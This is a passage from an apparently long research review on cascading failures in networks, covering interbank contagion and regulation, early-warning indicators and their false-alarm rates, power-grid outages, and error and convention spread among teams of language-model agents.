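The first default came after about 138 steps on average in both the normal and the transparent version, so the rule changed the network that initial failures reached without making those failures rarer. Banks also lent one another more under the rule, so the improvement didn't come from a smaller market. A ranking based on Katz centrality worked about as well as DebtRank, which suggests that spreading loans more evenly matters more than which measure is used.

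"Transparency" is a slightly misleading name for this experiment, because borrowers have to follow the ranking. Thurner and Poledna suggest that central banks should severely punish borrowers that don't. The simulations therefore don't show what would happen if a regulator published the scores and left banks free to ignore them. Some banks might even prefer to deal with a highly ranked bank because they expect a government to rescue it.

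In *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk*, Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2016) compared two ways of using such measures. The first is Basel III, an international agreement on bank regulation that requires systemically important banks to hold extra capital, from 1 to 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The second is a tax on each loan between banks, proportional to how much the loan raises the expected loss to the whole system. A bank can avoid the tax by borrowing from a different lender.

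In the simulations, the Basel III surcharges reduced large losses only slightly, and cascades still reached up to 20 banks. The tax almost eliminated large losses without reducing lending between banks. Surcharges two or three times as large did reduce losses, but they reduced lending by roughly the same factor.

Larger surcharges also caused more firms to fail together. A bank that has lost money must cut its lending to meet the capital requirement. This leaves firms short of cash, and their defaults cause further losses for banks. A static map of loans between banks doesn't include this feedback loop.

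Poledna and colleagues also object that the Basel III score relies mostly on a bank's assets, which show how much the bank could lose if others failed. The damage a bank could do to others depends on its debts. When they based the surcharge on debts between banks, it reduced the largest losses. Basing it on loans to other banks instead made medium losses more likely, and the largest ones remained.

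These results come from models in which banks follow simple rules and can't hide their dealings. Real banks could lower a published score by replacing loans with contracts or shared assets that the score leaves out. The simulations are good evidence that a ranking can reshape a network, but weaker evidence that a real tax would work as well.

The same problem would arise if developers ranked AI agents by the damage their failure would do and then sent less work to the top-ranked agent. Its tasks would go to other agents, whose failure would then do more damage, so the developers would have to recalculate the ranking.

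### AI agents that distrust or lose partners

Experiments with language-model agents provide evidence about distrust and imposed isolation, but much less about agents that choose their own partners. In Niu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, agents used a report's stated reliability to decide how much to distrust it, so they did not have to learn from experience which partner was unreliable.

Jamshidi's 2026 defence combined isolation of the worst agents with fact-checking and lower weights for unreliable agents, and it reduced the average reproduction number by a quarter. In a group of six where everyone reads everyone, isolating one agent leaves each of the others with four sources instead of five. If nothing else changed, this would reduce the reproduction number by a fifth, so the combined result doesn't show how much the fact-checking added. It also doesn't show how agents rewire their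 own connections, because the defence made the cuts.

In 2025, the AI Village agents could have ignored the empty contact list but kept trusting it. Dropping a partner helps only if an agent recognises the error. Too much distrust can also suppress correct objections, as it did in Anthropic's experiments.

The model by Gross and colleagues suggests two things to measure when agents can choose whom to read. One is how quickly they drop a misleading partner compared with how quickly that partner corrects itself. The other is where their new links go. If ten agents each drop an unreliable source and all turn to the agent with the best record, they create a star network with that agent at its hub. An error at the hub would then reach all ten, even though each chose sensibly.

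### What it means if adoption rates vary with topology

In Xie and colleagues' codeword experiment, the fitted adoption rate per link, β, was much higher in a one-way chain than in a fully linked group. Either the agents behave differently in different networks, or the equation describes their behaviour wrongly.

A wrong equation can produce such a drop by itself. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of adopting a claim if at least one source states it, however many others repeat it. With one source, an analyst correctly finds that β is 0.6. With four sources that all state the claim, the analyst assumes four independent chances, solves 1 − (1 − β)⁴ = 0.6 and gets a β of about 0.2, even though the agent's rule hasn't changed.

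Agents may also divide their attention. If an agent that reads four messages gives each of them less weight, it is responding to the number of links, but it is still following a fixed rule. An analyst could write that rule into the model once and use it for every topology.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having exactly one source state the claim while varying the number of other sources. If adoption falls as the number of other sources grows, the agent is dividing its attention or treating their silence as evidence against the claim. If adoption stays the same, the drop in β probably comes from counting repeated statements as independent chances of adoption.

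Adaptation requires that an agent react differently to the same messages because of what happened earlier. A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed during a task, so anything the agent has learned from its partners is in its context or in files it can read. An analyst can therefore test for adaptation by erasing that history, repeating the messages and checking whether the response changes, which isn't possible with a trading firm or a bank.

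A misspecified model is the more likely explanation for the codeword experiment, because agents that copied a harmless word for five rounds had no failures to learn from and no reason to distrust anyone. The fitted β also differed between CrewAI and LangGraph when both used a star topology, so it must depend on the agents' instructions and the order in which they act, as well as the topology.

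## Early warning of an approaching cascade

Operators want to know about a cascade while they can still prevent it by cutting links or adding capacity. But people use "early warning" for three different claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Typical indicator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system is fragile | A spectral radius near or above 1, or a change in network structure | Whether a shock will come, and when |
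| A cascade is near | Slower recovery from small disturbances | Whether the trend will continue |
| A cascade has begun | Early failures that each cause more than one other | How far it will spread |

A system can be fragile for years without a cascade, like the networks just inside the upper boundary of Watts's model.

### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its normal state nears instability. It is the best-known basis for claiming that a cascade is near, and it works in five steps.

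1. After a small disturbance, a stable system returns to its normal state. Suppose a share λ of the deviation is left after each time step.
2. Some condition, such as the amount of borrowing in a market, slowly changes and weakens this return, so λ rises towards 1.
3. Deviations last longer, so each measurement is more like the previous one. The correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals λ in this simple model.
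4. New disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. If the disturbances have variance σ², the measurements have variance σ²/(1 − λ²).
5. At λ = 1 the system no longer returns, and a small disturbance can carry it into a different state.

| λ | Time for a deviation to halve | Variance of the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 5.3σ² |
| 0.98 | 34 steps | 25σ² |

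In a linear network, the spectral radius corresponds to λ. An analyst who can't see the connections can therefore estimate how close the network is to instability by watching how quickly it recovers from a disturbance.

A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second shows the same effect. It clears a backlog of 1,000 requests in 2.5 seconds if 600 new ones arrive each second, in 10 seconds if 900 arrive, and in 100 seconds if 990 arrive. But the method would miss the retry failure described earlier, because small bursts cause no retries, so the server recovers from them as fast as it would if clients never retried.

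*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: the system starts from a fixed resting state, the slowing shows up in whatever the analyst measures, and the change comes from a loss of stability rather than a large shock. It also cites abrupt changes that came without warning, warnings with no abrupt change after them, and false signals from correlated disturbances.

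The distinction between kinds of tipping in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains some of these misses. Slowing down occurs when a gradual change removes the stable state. Tipping can occur without it when a large random shock pushes a system out of a state that is still stable, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up.

In a model of two coupled systems, *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where the upstream system gives a warning but the downstream one doesn't. A company that monitors only its own service may therefore see nothing unusual until the database it depends on fails.

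*Human Values Matter* (2026) also applies the idea to simulated communities of language-model agents. The lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.985 under one set of values and 0.958 under another. In the simple model above, a deviation would take about 46 steps to halve in the first case and 16 in the second. The slower recovery is evidence that the first community was more fragile, but it doesn't predict when either would collapse.

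### Slowing down before market crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues looked for slowing down in three US and two European stock indices before major crashes, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 (*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, 2016). Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all, but variance generally rose. This is consistent with the variance formula, in which larger disturbances increase σ² without changing λ. Guttal and colleagues infer that growing shocks pushed the markets out of a state that was still stable.

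An analysis of 115 years of Dow Jones data found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Nine of these preceded a crisis and seven were false alarms. However, one of the nine began in June 1926, more than three years before the 1929 crash, and another began in December 1995, more than four years before the crash of March 2000. With gaps that long, some of the matches may be coincidences.

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) examined six financial series before four crises, using three indicators and two lengths of record, for a total of 36 tests. Many trends looked highly significant at first, but successive measurements shared most of their data, which can produce a trend by chance. After correction for this, two results were significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance alone would produce. One came from the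 way the method sorted the data into bins. The other was rising autocorrelation in the 200 trading days before the crash of October 1987, but autocorrelation fell over the 500 days before it, so the evidence for slowing down is weak even in 1987.

Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* tests for warning signs before seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025, using 39 combinations of settings for each measurement. Before five of the crashes, the autocorrelation of bitcoin's price rose significantly in 67 to 85 percent of the combinations. Before the crashes of February and October 2025, it did so in 3 and 10 percent, respectively. Sudden news about tariffs set off both crashes, and prices reacted within minutes, so there may have been no slow approach to detect.

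Comparing the October crash with the crash of August 2024 also shows the danger of generalizing from a single event. In October, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price, which suggested that analysts had been watching the wrong variable. The pattern in August 2024 was almost the reverse.

The balance between urgent buying and urgent selling became less variable before all six crashes with suitable data. In four of them, the drop in variability was larger than in 95 percent of 300 ordinary periods.

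### The Dutch interbank network before 2008

Network indicators track changes in who deals with whom. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, studied 44 quarterly maps of lending among about 100 Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. They found no sign of the crisis in the number of banks or the density of links, so they counted small patterns, such as pairs of banks that lent to each other.

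They compared each count with the number expected in random networks and expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a z-score. For example, if random networks have 200 mutual pairs on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the real network has 170, the z-score is −3. The result depended on which properties the random networks shared with the real one.

| What the random networks keep | Mutual pairs before 2005 | 2005–2007 | 2008 |
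|---|---|---|---|
| The total number of links | Well above expectation | Still above expectation | Abrupt drop to near expectation |
| Each bank's number of lenders and borrowers | Close to expectation | Increasingly below expectation | Furthest below expectation |

The second comparison is more realistic because large banks with many partners will often lend to each other by chance. It shows a three-year build-up, whereas the first shows an abrupt change in 2008.

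From mid-2000 to the end of 2004, there were also unusually many loops in which bank A lent to B, B to C and C to A, with no loans in the opposite direction. A bank in such a loop may not know that its own risk can come back to it through the others, and may therefore charge too little interest.

These signals disappear if an analyst reconstructs the network from each bank's totals, because the reconstruction is a typical random network with those totals. The 100 plausible networks that Bardoscia and colleagues generated for European banks might therefore not have shown such a change.

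The Dutch study covers one crisis in one country and was done after the crisis, when its timing was known. It sets no alarm level, so the signal's rate of false alarms is unknown. The study also suggests that mutual lending declined because, in calm times, banks accepted almost anyone as a partner. If so, the signal reflected confidence among banks and doesn't by itself establish that a crisis was near.

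Diks and colleagues cite a positive result by Quax and colleagues (2013), who studied the prices of interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed for variable interest payments. Their indicator, the information dissipation length, measures how far the influence of one part of a system reaches before it fades. It rose before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. This is again a single event, and swap prices are only indirect evidence of how much banks depended on one another.

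*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (Gatfaoui and de Peretti, 2019) treats ten European stock markets as a network, with an edge between two markets if one's returns helped to predict the other's. Groups of connected markets appeared and disappeared rapidly, or "flickered", about a year before the market entered a new phase. But only three such changes occurred between 1998 and 2014, and two were the ends of crises. Someone who saw the flickering would have known that a change might be coming, but not whether it would be for the worse.

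### How often an alarm is right

An indicator that catches most cascades can still be wrong nearly every time it gives an alarm if cascades are rare. Suppose a cascade occurs on one day in 500, and the indicator catches 90 percent of cascades and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would catch 180 of 200 cascades and give 4,990 false alarms, so only about 3.5 percent of its alarms would be correct.

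| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a cascade | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Ordinary days | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
| Total | 5,170 | 94,830 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 alarms, or about 3.5 percent, are right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.18 percent for half of alarms to be right.

The indicator is still useful, since an alarm raises the chance of a cascade from 0.2 to 3.5 percent. This could justify a minor precaution, such as postponing a software update, but rarely a shutdown. If a second indicator were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, a cascade would occur on about 39 percent of the days when both gave an alarm. But two indicators based on the same prices will often be wrong together.

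In the crypto study, an order-flow alarm set to go off in 5 percent of ordinary periods would have caught four of six crashes. By the same calculation, about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct, given seven major crashes in four years, or roughly one every 200 days. Garcia Seuma also concludes that the signal is too weak to warn of individual crashes.

### A warning model for AI vendors

In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Alex Leytes of the software company NICE Actimize presents a model that scores AI vendors by whether an attack on them would cause a cascade among banks. Leytes tested it on an artificial system with 60 vendors and 220 banks and reports an AUROC of 0.82.

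The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen vendor that causes a cascade than to a randomly chosen vendor that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common cascades are, so it can't show what share of alarms would be right.

If the scores of cascade and non-cascade cases follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.82 catches only about 36 percent of cascades at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If one case in 500 is a cascade, about 1.4 percent of the model's alarms would be correct. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the indicator that caught 90 percent of cascades has an AUROC of about 0.98.

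How Leytes generated the right answers matters more than the score. The paper describes the target as whether a vendor would trigger a cascade in a separate simulation. But the formula it gives for the cascade label is a random draw with

log-odds = −2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patch delay in days.

Severity measures how bad an incident is, from 0 to 1, and criticality measures how important the vendor is. With a severity of 0.3, a criticality of 15 and a patch delay of 12 days, the chance of a cascade is about 34 percent. It rises to about 80 percent if the criticality is 60 instead.

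The model's inputs include the vendor's criticality, its patch delay, and the average and maximum severity of its past incidents, which are the same quantities used in the formula the model has to recover. The formula has no term for which banks use the vendor or what the banks owe one another, so the model's AUROC of 0.82 doesn't show whether it can predict contagion. Removing the network data lowered the AUROC only to 0.80.

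Such a test can show that the software works and can find a known pattern in noisy data, but not that real attacks follow the pattern. When Leytes tested the model on a new system generated with the same formulas, the AUROC was 0.79, but this was still a test on artificial data. Leytes states that the numbers are not forecasts for any real institution.

A better artificial test would take its targets from the paper's own contagion simulation, and a convincing test would use real incidents. Even then, the score would show which vendors make the system fragile, but not when an attack is coming.

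### Warnings from the logs of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents fail often enough to provide real test cases. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) monitored 165 runs of a three-agent team that answered research questions. Their system gave a warning if, for example, the agents repeated themselves, stopped finding new information or used a tool that kept failing.

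| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 56 | 11 |
| Usable answer | 27 | 71 |

About two-thirds of the warned runs failed, which looks far better than 3.5 percent, mainly because 41 percent of all runs failed. If only 5 percent of runs had failed, about 14 percent of the same system's warnings would have been right.

A "usable" answer can also be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 30 of the usable answers, and only 12 were correct. If every agent accepts a false claim, the run can go smoothly and give no warning.

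Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to check a team's work after every step. The model looks for the decisive error, the earliest step where a correction could still have made the run succeed. In tests, it gave a false alarm in 2.4 percent of successful runs and found the exact step in 59.5 percent of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, gave false alarms in 43.2 percent of successful runs and found the exact step in 54 percent of failed ones.

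The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs in which an agent misused a tool or strayed from its task, and ordinary teams often recover from such mistakes. The method tries to catch an error that an agent has just made, before the others build on it, rather than predict errors in advance.

A third approach uses the shape of the network. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution*, calculate a curvature for each link between agents. The curvature is positive if the two agents' other contacts largely overlap and negative if the link connects separate groups. Their system learns how curvature and message content normally change together, and warns when they depart from that pattern.

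In tests on about 4,000 runs with 12 to 15 agents each, the combined system had an AUROC of 0.83 for failures without an attacker, compared with 0.69 for curvature alone and 0.62 for message content alone. A dense network can indicate good teamwork as well as trouble, and curvature alone gave false alarms in 32 percent of healthy periods of close cooperation, compared with 7 percent for the combined system.

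Luo and colleagues report that the warning came an average of 3.4 rounds early in these failures. They define this lead as the time between the warning and the first openly harmful or improper message, but they also write that these failures contained no such messages, so it is unclear what the 3.4 rounds measure.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can look like a false alarm if operators act on it and prevent the cascade. If operators in the base-rate example prevented half of the 180 cascades that the indicator catches, a cascade would follow 1.7 percent of alarms instead of 3.5 percent. An analyst who judged the indicator by this record might switch it off, even though the percentage fell because operators had acted on its alarms.

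A warning can also cause a cascade. Diks and colleagues point out that people in markets react to warnings, which may start or speed up the crisis. Banks can also respond to published risk scores by changing partners. Suppose investors sell after every alarm, and their selling turns 1 percent of the 4,990 false alarms into crashes. That adds about 50 crashes, so the indicator does more harm than good unless it helps prevent at least 28 percent of the crashes it correctly predicts.

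Developers of AI agents can measure these effects by acting on a random half of the alarms in a test system and comparing the outcomes, which a regulator can hardly do with warnings about banks.

### How little time is left

Many indicators are too slow to warn of a cascade among trading programs. A one-hour average of five-minute data contains 12 values, and only two of them reflect a sudden change ten minutes after it happens.

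Early growth in failures is a faster signal, but it takes several rounds to recognise. Suppose each failure causes two more in a system of 1,000 actors. When 8 failures follow 4, the estimated reproduction number is 2, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 3.9, so the cascade could still be dying out. When 16 follow 8, the interval is about 1.1 to 3.2, so growth is fairly certain, provided the failures are causing one another and don't have a common cause. By then 31 actors have failed, and five more rounds would bring down the rest. That leaves operators 50 minutes if a round takes ten minutes, but only half a second if it takes 100 milliseconds.

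For fast cascades, the response therefore has to be automatic and the monitor has to check often, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. A monitor that checks every second makes 23,400 checks in a US trading day of six and a half hours. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per check would produce more than two false alarms a day on average. The automatic response, like the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, has to disrupt little enough that this many false alarms are tolerable.

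Teams of AI agents can allow more time to act on a warning, because a developer can make each agent wait until a monitor has checked the previous step. In the failed runs with a warning that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 58 percent of the text processing came after the first warning. Stopping at that point would have avoided this processing, but some runs with warnings went on to produce usable answers.

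## How much topology alone explains

A spectral radius above 1 or a badly placed hub can indicate that a system is fragile, but both inferences depend on assumptions about how the actors respond to one another. An analyst can test whether topology alone explains an outcome by changing the actors' behaviour while keeping their connections fixed.

### A test of topological sufficiency

Topology is sufficient for an outcome if, on a fixed network, the outcome stays the same across a stated range of actor behaviour. The range must be stated because the claim depends on it. If actors may behave in any way, the claim that topology is sufficient for a cascade is false, because they may ignore one another and then no network produces a cascade. If the analyst allows only one response rule, the claim is empty, because behaviour doesn't vary and every outcome passes the test.

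How much topology explains also depends on whether the analyst is asking if a cascade can start, how large it will be, or which actor is the most dangerous. One hypothetical example is a hub linked in both directions to four other language-model agents, a network with a spectral radius of 2. The agents drop an error at a rate δ of 0.4, and the chance β that an error passes along a link in one round is between 0.25 and 0.5. The equations that Xie and colleagues use give these results.

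| Outcome | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the error per round | 10% | 60% |
| Share of agents with the error in the long run | 15% | 47% |
| Early spread from the hub, compared with spread from another agent | Twice as wide | Twice as wide |

Topology is enough here to show that the error can spread and that the hub is the worst place for it to start, but not to predict how many agents will have it. If the range of β started at 0.1, the error would die out at the lower end, so topology alone would no longer be enough to determine whether a cascade can start.

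The ranking depends on the agents being alike. If the hub's messages persuade the other agents less than a quarter as often as their messages persuade the hub, an error that starts at one of them spreads further than one that starts at the hub.

Changing the network while keeping behaviour fixed tests whether topology makes a difference. Topology does not affect the reproduction number when agents divide a fixed budget of messages among their neighbours and are all equally easy to convince.

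### One network under six response rules

Harush and Barzel (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of information flow in complex networks*, ran six response rules from biology and epidemiology on the same networks. They slightly disturbed one node at a time and measured how the others reacted. They then held one of the other nodes fixed and measured what share of the total reaction disappeared. The flow through the fixed node is this share, averaged over all the disturbed nodes.

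On a network with equal, two-way links, the flow through a node with k links is roughly proportional to k^ω, where the exponent ω depends only on the response rule.

| Response rule | ω | Flow through a node with 100 links, compared with one with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 5/3 | 46 times |
| Gene regulation with a gradual response | 2/3 | 4.6 times |
| Epidemic, or biochemical reactions | 0 | The same |
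| Gene regulation with a steep response, or cooperation between species | −1 | One tenth |

The two versions of gene regulation use the same equation and differ only in the steepness of the response. Changing the steepness turns the hubs from the most important carriers of a disturbance into the least important. In the epidemic, a hub can pass a disturbance to more neighbours but barely reacts to one itself, because it is almost certain to be infected already, and these two effects cancel out.

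Topology alone is therefore not enough to rank nodes across these rules. But Harush and Barzel found, in 24 combinations of networks and rules, that a node's links predict its flow well once the rule is known. The study covers only small disturbances to a system that has settled down, and it ranks nodes by what they pass on, not by the damage they would do if they failed first.

### A weak predictor for language-model agents

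*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested how well a few simple facts about a network predict the spread of a change among language-model agents. Groups of 4 to 11 agents, all running the model Qwen3-8B, answered yes-or-no questions about values such as independence and national security. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers pushed one agent towards an extreme by adding biased messages to its input, and measured how far the final agents' scores moved as a fraction of the intended push.

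They also measured each agent's sensitivity separately. If the average score of the messages an agent reads rises by 1 point and its own score rises by 0.6, its sensitivity is 0.6. Their predictor is

sensitivity × share of final agents within reach / (1 + number of agents that the pushed agent reads).

An agent with a sensitivity of 0.8 that reads three others and can reach every final agent gets a prediction of 0.8/4, or 0.2.

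Across 144 cases, the predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured changes, so they explained about 12 percent of the variance. The correlation was 0.67 on meshes, 0.52 on chains and −0.23 on stars. The six topologies had an average of 24 cases each, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.23 from no relationship.

Liu and colleagues interpret the other 88 percent as a sign that interactions between the agents add something that simple graph statistics and sensitivity can't capture. Some of the 88 percent probably comes from the formula itself. The formula applies the sensitivity only once, however many agents the change passes through, whereas in a linear model a sensitivity of 0.8 would leave about a third of the change after five steps. It also treats a final agent the same whether it has one route to the source or several. Scoring errors and combining networks of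 different sizes may lower the explained share further.

The result is good evidence against this formula but weak evidence against network models in general. Yu and colleagues measured link weights that predicted a system's reactions to errors much better, but those weights include each agent's response, so their success doesn't show that topology alone is sufficient.

Another experiment in *ValueFlow* comes closer to testing whether topology is sufficient. Agents were arranged in layers of five, and each read all five answers from the previous layer. The network and the model stayed the same, but the questions covered three different values, for which the agents' sensitivity was 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. The change persisted across layers at the highest sensitivity and faded within the early layers at the lowest. In a linear model, 94, 21 and 2 percent of the change would remain after three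 layers. Because only the subject of the questions differed, topology alone was not sufficient to explain the size of the effect.

Sensitivity also depends on an agent's task. In a writing team, a planner wrote an outline, a drafter turned it into an essay and a reviser polished it. Liu and colleagues told only the planner to favour national security, for which the model's sensitivity was 0.81. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outline's support for this value rose from 4 to 7. A linear model would predict about 6 for the finished essay, which scored 7. The drafter had to write from the outline and the reviser was not supposed to add claims, so neither had much reason to correct the slant. The scale also ends at 7, so it could have hidden small differences.

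### Overturning a convention in a large group

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of up to 100,000 simulated agents playing the naming game. In each game, two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" and "short", and succeed if they choose the same one. Each agent remembers its last five games, and a fixed policy sets its chance of choosing each word for each possible memory. The policies came from four models released in 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

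Tests of a convention's stability started with 10,000 agents that all agreed on a word. Some agents were then committed, meaning that they always said the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives medians over all four models, 11 pairs of words and both directions of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Most unequal network | Nearly equal network |
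|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The number of links accounts for almost all of these differences. Agents play in proportion to their links, and on the most unequal network the best-connected 2.5 percent have about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6. The 2.6 percent of agents at the hubs therefore fill about 16 percent of the places in all games, the same share as 16 percent of agents chosen at random or the 35 percent with the fewest links. On the nearly equal network, this share is about 13 percent for all three positions. In the typical case, the outcome depends on how often the committed agents play rather than on how many there are.

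The four models behaved differently on the same networks, so the study also tests whether topology alone is enough to rank positions by critical share. The critical share was never higher at hubs than at random positions, or at random positions than at the agents with the fewest links. Topology was therefore enough to rank the positions within this range of behaviour.

Topology alone was far from enough to explain the critical share, the fraction of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn some of Llama's conventions, and a few others collapsed with none. Three of QwQ's conventions survived until 97.7 percent of the agents were committed, even when the committed agents included all the hubs.

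The safest network also depended on the model. With Phi-4, overturning the word its agents usually preferred took 28.8 percent of agents at random positions when everyone could meet everyone, but only 12.8 percent when each agent had four neighbours. GPT-4o followed the same pattern. Llama showed the reverse, with 23.7 percent needed when everyone could meet everyone and 30.7 percent with four neighbours. QwQ showed no clear trend for its preferred words.

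The winning word depended mostly on the model. Excluding two Llama pairs that often failed to reach agreement, the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Given the pair "tall" and "short", its agents almost always settled on "tall" when every agent could meet every other, and on "short" when each had four neighbours.

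Passaro and colleagues also separated the effect of how many links an agent has from the effect of who its partners are. In a control version, they reshuffled all the links before every game, so each agent kept its number of links but had no lasting neighbours. This sped up agreement for most word pairs, by 14 percent at the median, because fixed neighbours can hold on to a local convention that conflicts with everyone else's.

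For one Llama pair, "young" and "old", groups of 1,000 or more agents never agreed when everyone could meet everyone. They agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but never when the four neighbours were reshuffled. Each agent has four links in both the fixed and reshuffled versions, so the number of links can't explain the difference.

The agents remember words but not their partners' names, so an agent can't learn that one neighbour never changes its word. It also can't stop listening to that neighbour or look for another. Passaro and colleagues report that the policies closely reproduce simulations with live models, but this result covers only the same simple game. The ranking of positions may not hold for agents that can recognise and avoid a hub that never changes its word.

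### Power grids as an independent test

Power grids offer a test in which adaptation matters less, because physical laws determine how electricity moves after a line fails. The flow shifts to all the remaining routes at once, not just the nearest, so a distant line may overload next.

*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compares two topological measures of the damage from simulated attacks with the size of the blackout in a power-flow simulation. The attacks were on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. Each attack removed up to ten nodes (such as substations), chosen at random or by their links, position or traffic.

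| Measure of damage | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|
| Average distance between nodes | On the nodes with the highest betweenness |
| Lost connections to generators | On the nodes with the most links |
| Simulated blackout | On the nodes that carry the most power |

Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72 percent of demand on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes. The loss of connections to generators correlated with blackout size at 0.48 across all simulations, but at only 0.14 in attacks based on betweenness. Many attacks that cut less than 10 percent of these connections still caused very large blackouts.

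By all three measures, attacks on well-connected, central or busy nodes are worse than random failures. A map of the grid is therefore useful for a rough ranking but unreliable for choosing between protection plans. The blackouts also came from a simplified simulation, but it includes the flow of power, which the topological measures leave out.

Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, addressed this problem by building a different network. They simulated the loss of every pair among 2,896 lines and transformers in a model of the Polish grid, about 4.2 million cases. Only 3,170 of these led to further failures. They sorted the failures into successive generations, then estimated how many further failures each component's failure causes on average, and which components fail as a result. If two components failed together and three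 more followed, they counted each of the two as having caused 1.5 failures.

The resulting network of influences looks very different from the physical grid. It reproduced the simulated distribution of cascade sizes well, except for the longest cascades. Adding up influences along all its paths, much as the revised DebtRank adds up losses, gave a ranking of the components most worth strengthening.

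Doubling the capacity of the top ten lines made cascades of 50 or more failures 94 percent rarer in the original simulation. In the middle of a cascade, each failure directly caused an average of 0.79 further failures, down from 0.92. In a simple branching model, that change reduces the average total from 12.5 failures to 4.8. In the more serious cases, the average number of further failures fell from 56 to 14, compared with 43 when the researchers chose ten lines by a standard engineering index.

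This is a success for network analysis but not for topology alone, because the influences include the laws of power flow, the load on each line and the settings of its protective switches. The influences describe the grid in one operating state, and a different pattern of demand could change them even if the physical grid stayed the same. The evidence also comes from a single simulator, so it doesn't show how much the upgrades would help in Poland.

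### Good forecasts from the wrong network

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the analyst has the right network. Prasse and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Predicting network dynamics without requiring the knowledge of the interaction graph*, assumed they knew the response rule but not the network. They observed the state of every node for a while, fitted a substitute network that reproduced these observations, and ran the response rule on it. The forecasts were accurate even though the substitute did not resemble the true network.

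*Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology* (Prasse and Van Mieghem, 2020), an earlier version, covers six processes, including an epidemic and the firing of neurons. The method was barely better than chance at identifying which links existed. Its forecasts failed in the long run only for a network of oscillators. Those forecasts stayed accurate until about twice the observation time and then diverged from the actual behavior, because the oscillators never settled into a steady state.

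A wrong network can still forecast accurately because nodes often move together. Suppose programs 2 and 3 always have the same load, and program 1 reacts only to program 3. An analyst who draws the link from program 2 instead will forecast program 1 perfectly. In a simulated epidemic with 1,000 nodes, 1,000 observations gave at most 32 independent equations for the 1,000 possible links into each node, so many different networks fitted the data equally well.

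An operator who relies on the wrong link and isolates program 2 to protect program 1 will achieve nothing. Prasse and Van Mieghem warn that a substitute network may also be useless if the process starts from a different state. Kang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ASIND*, used a method that estimates the response rules as well as the links, and also found that different networks can produce very similar behaviour over time.

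A network map that reproduces every failure in an outage in the right order may still be wrong about which connection to cut. Forecasting the rest of a cascade requires less knowledge of the topology than preventing the next one, but it still requires a fixed network and response rules that are known or can be estimated.

### Conditions that favour a topological explanation

Topology alone is most likely to explain a cascade when response rules are fixed, actors are similar, links are direct, and the network changes more slowly than the cascade spreads.

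Actors in the naming game follow a fixed rule. The banks in the ring that Caballero and Simsek describe don't, because they withdraw when they can't tell whether they are exposed. Even with a fixed rule, topology alone may not be enough to explain the outcome. Under an ordinary debt contract, the network that best absorbs small losses can be among the worst for large ones, so the analyst has to state a range of shocks as well as a range of behaviour.

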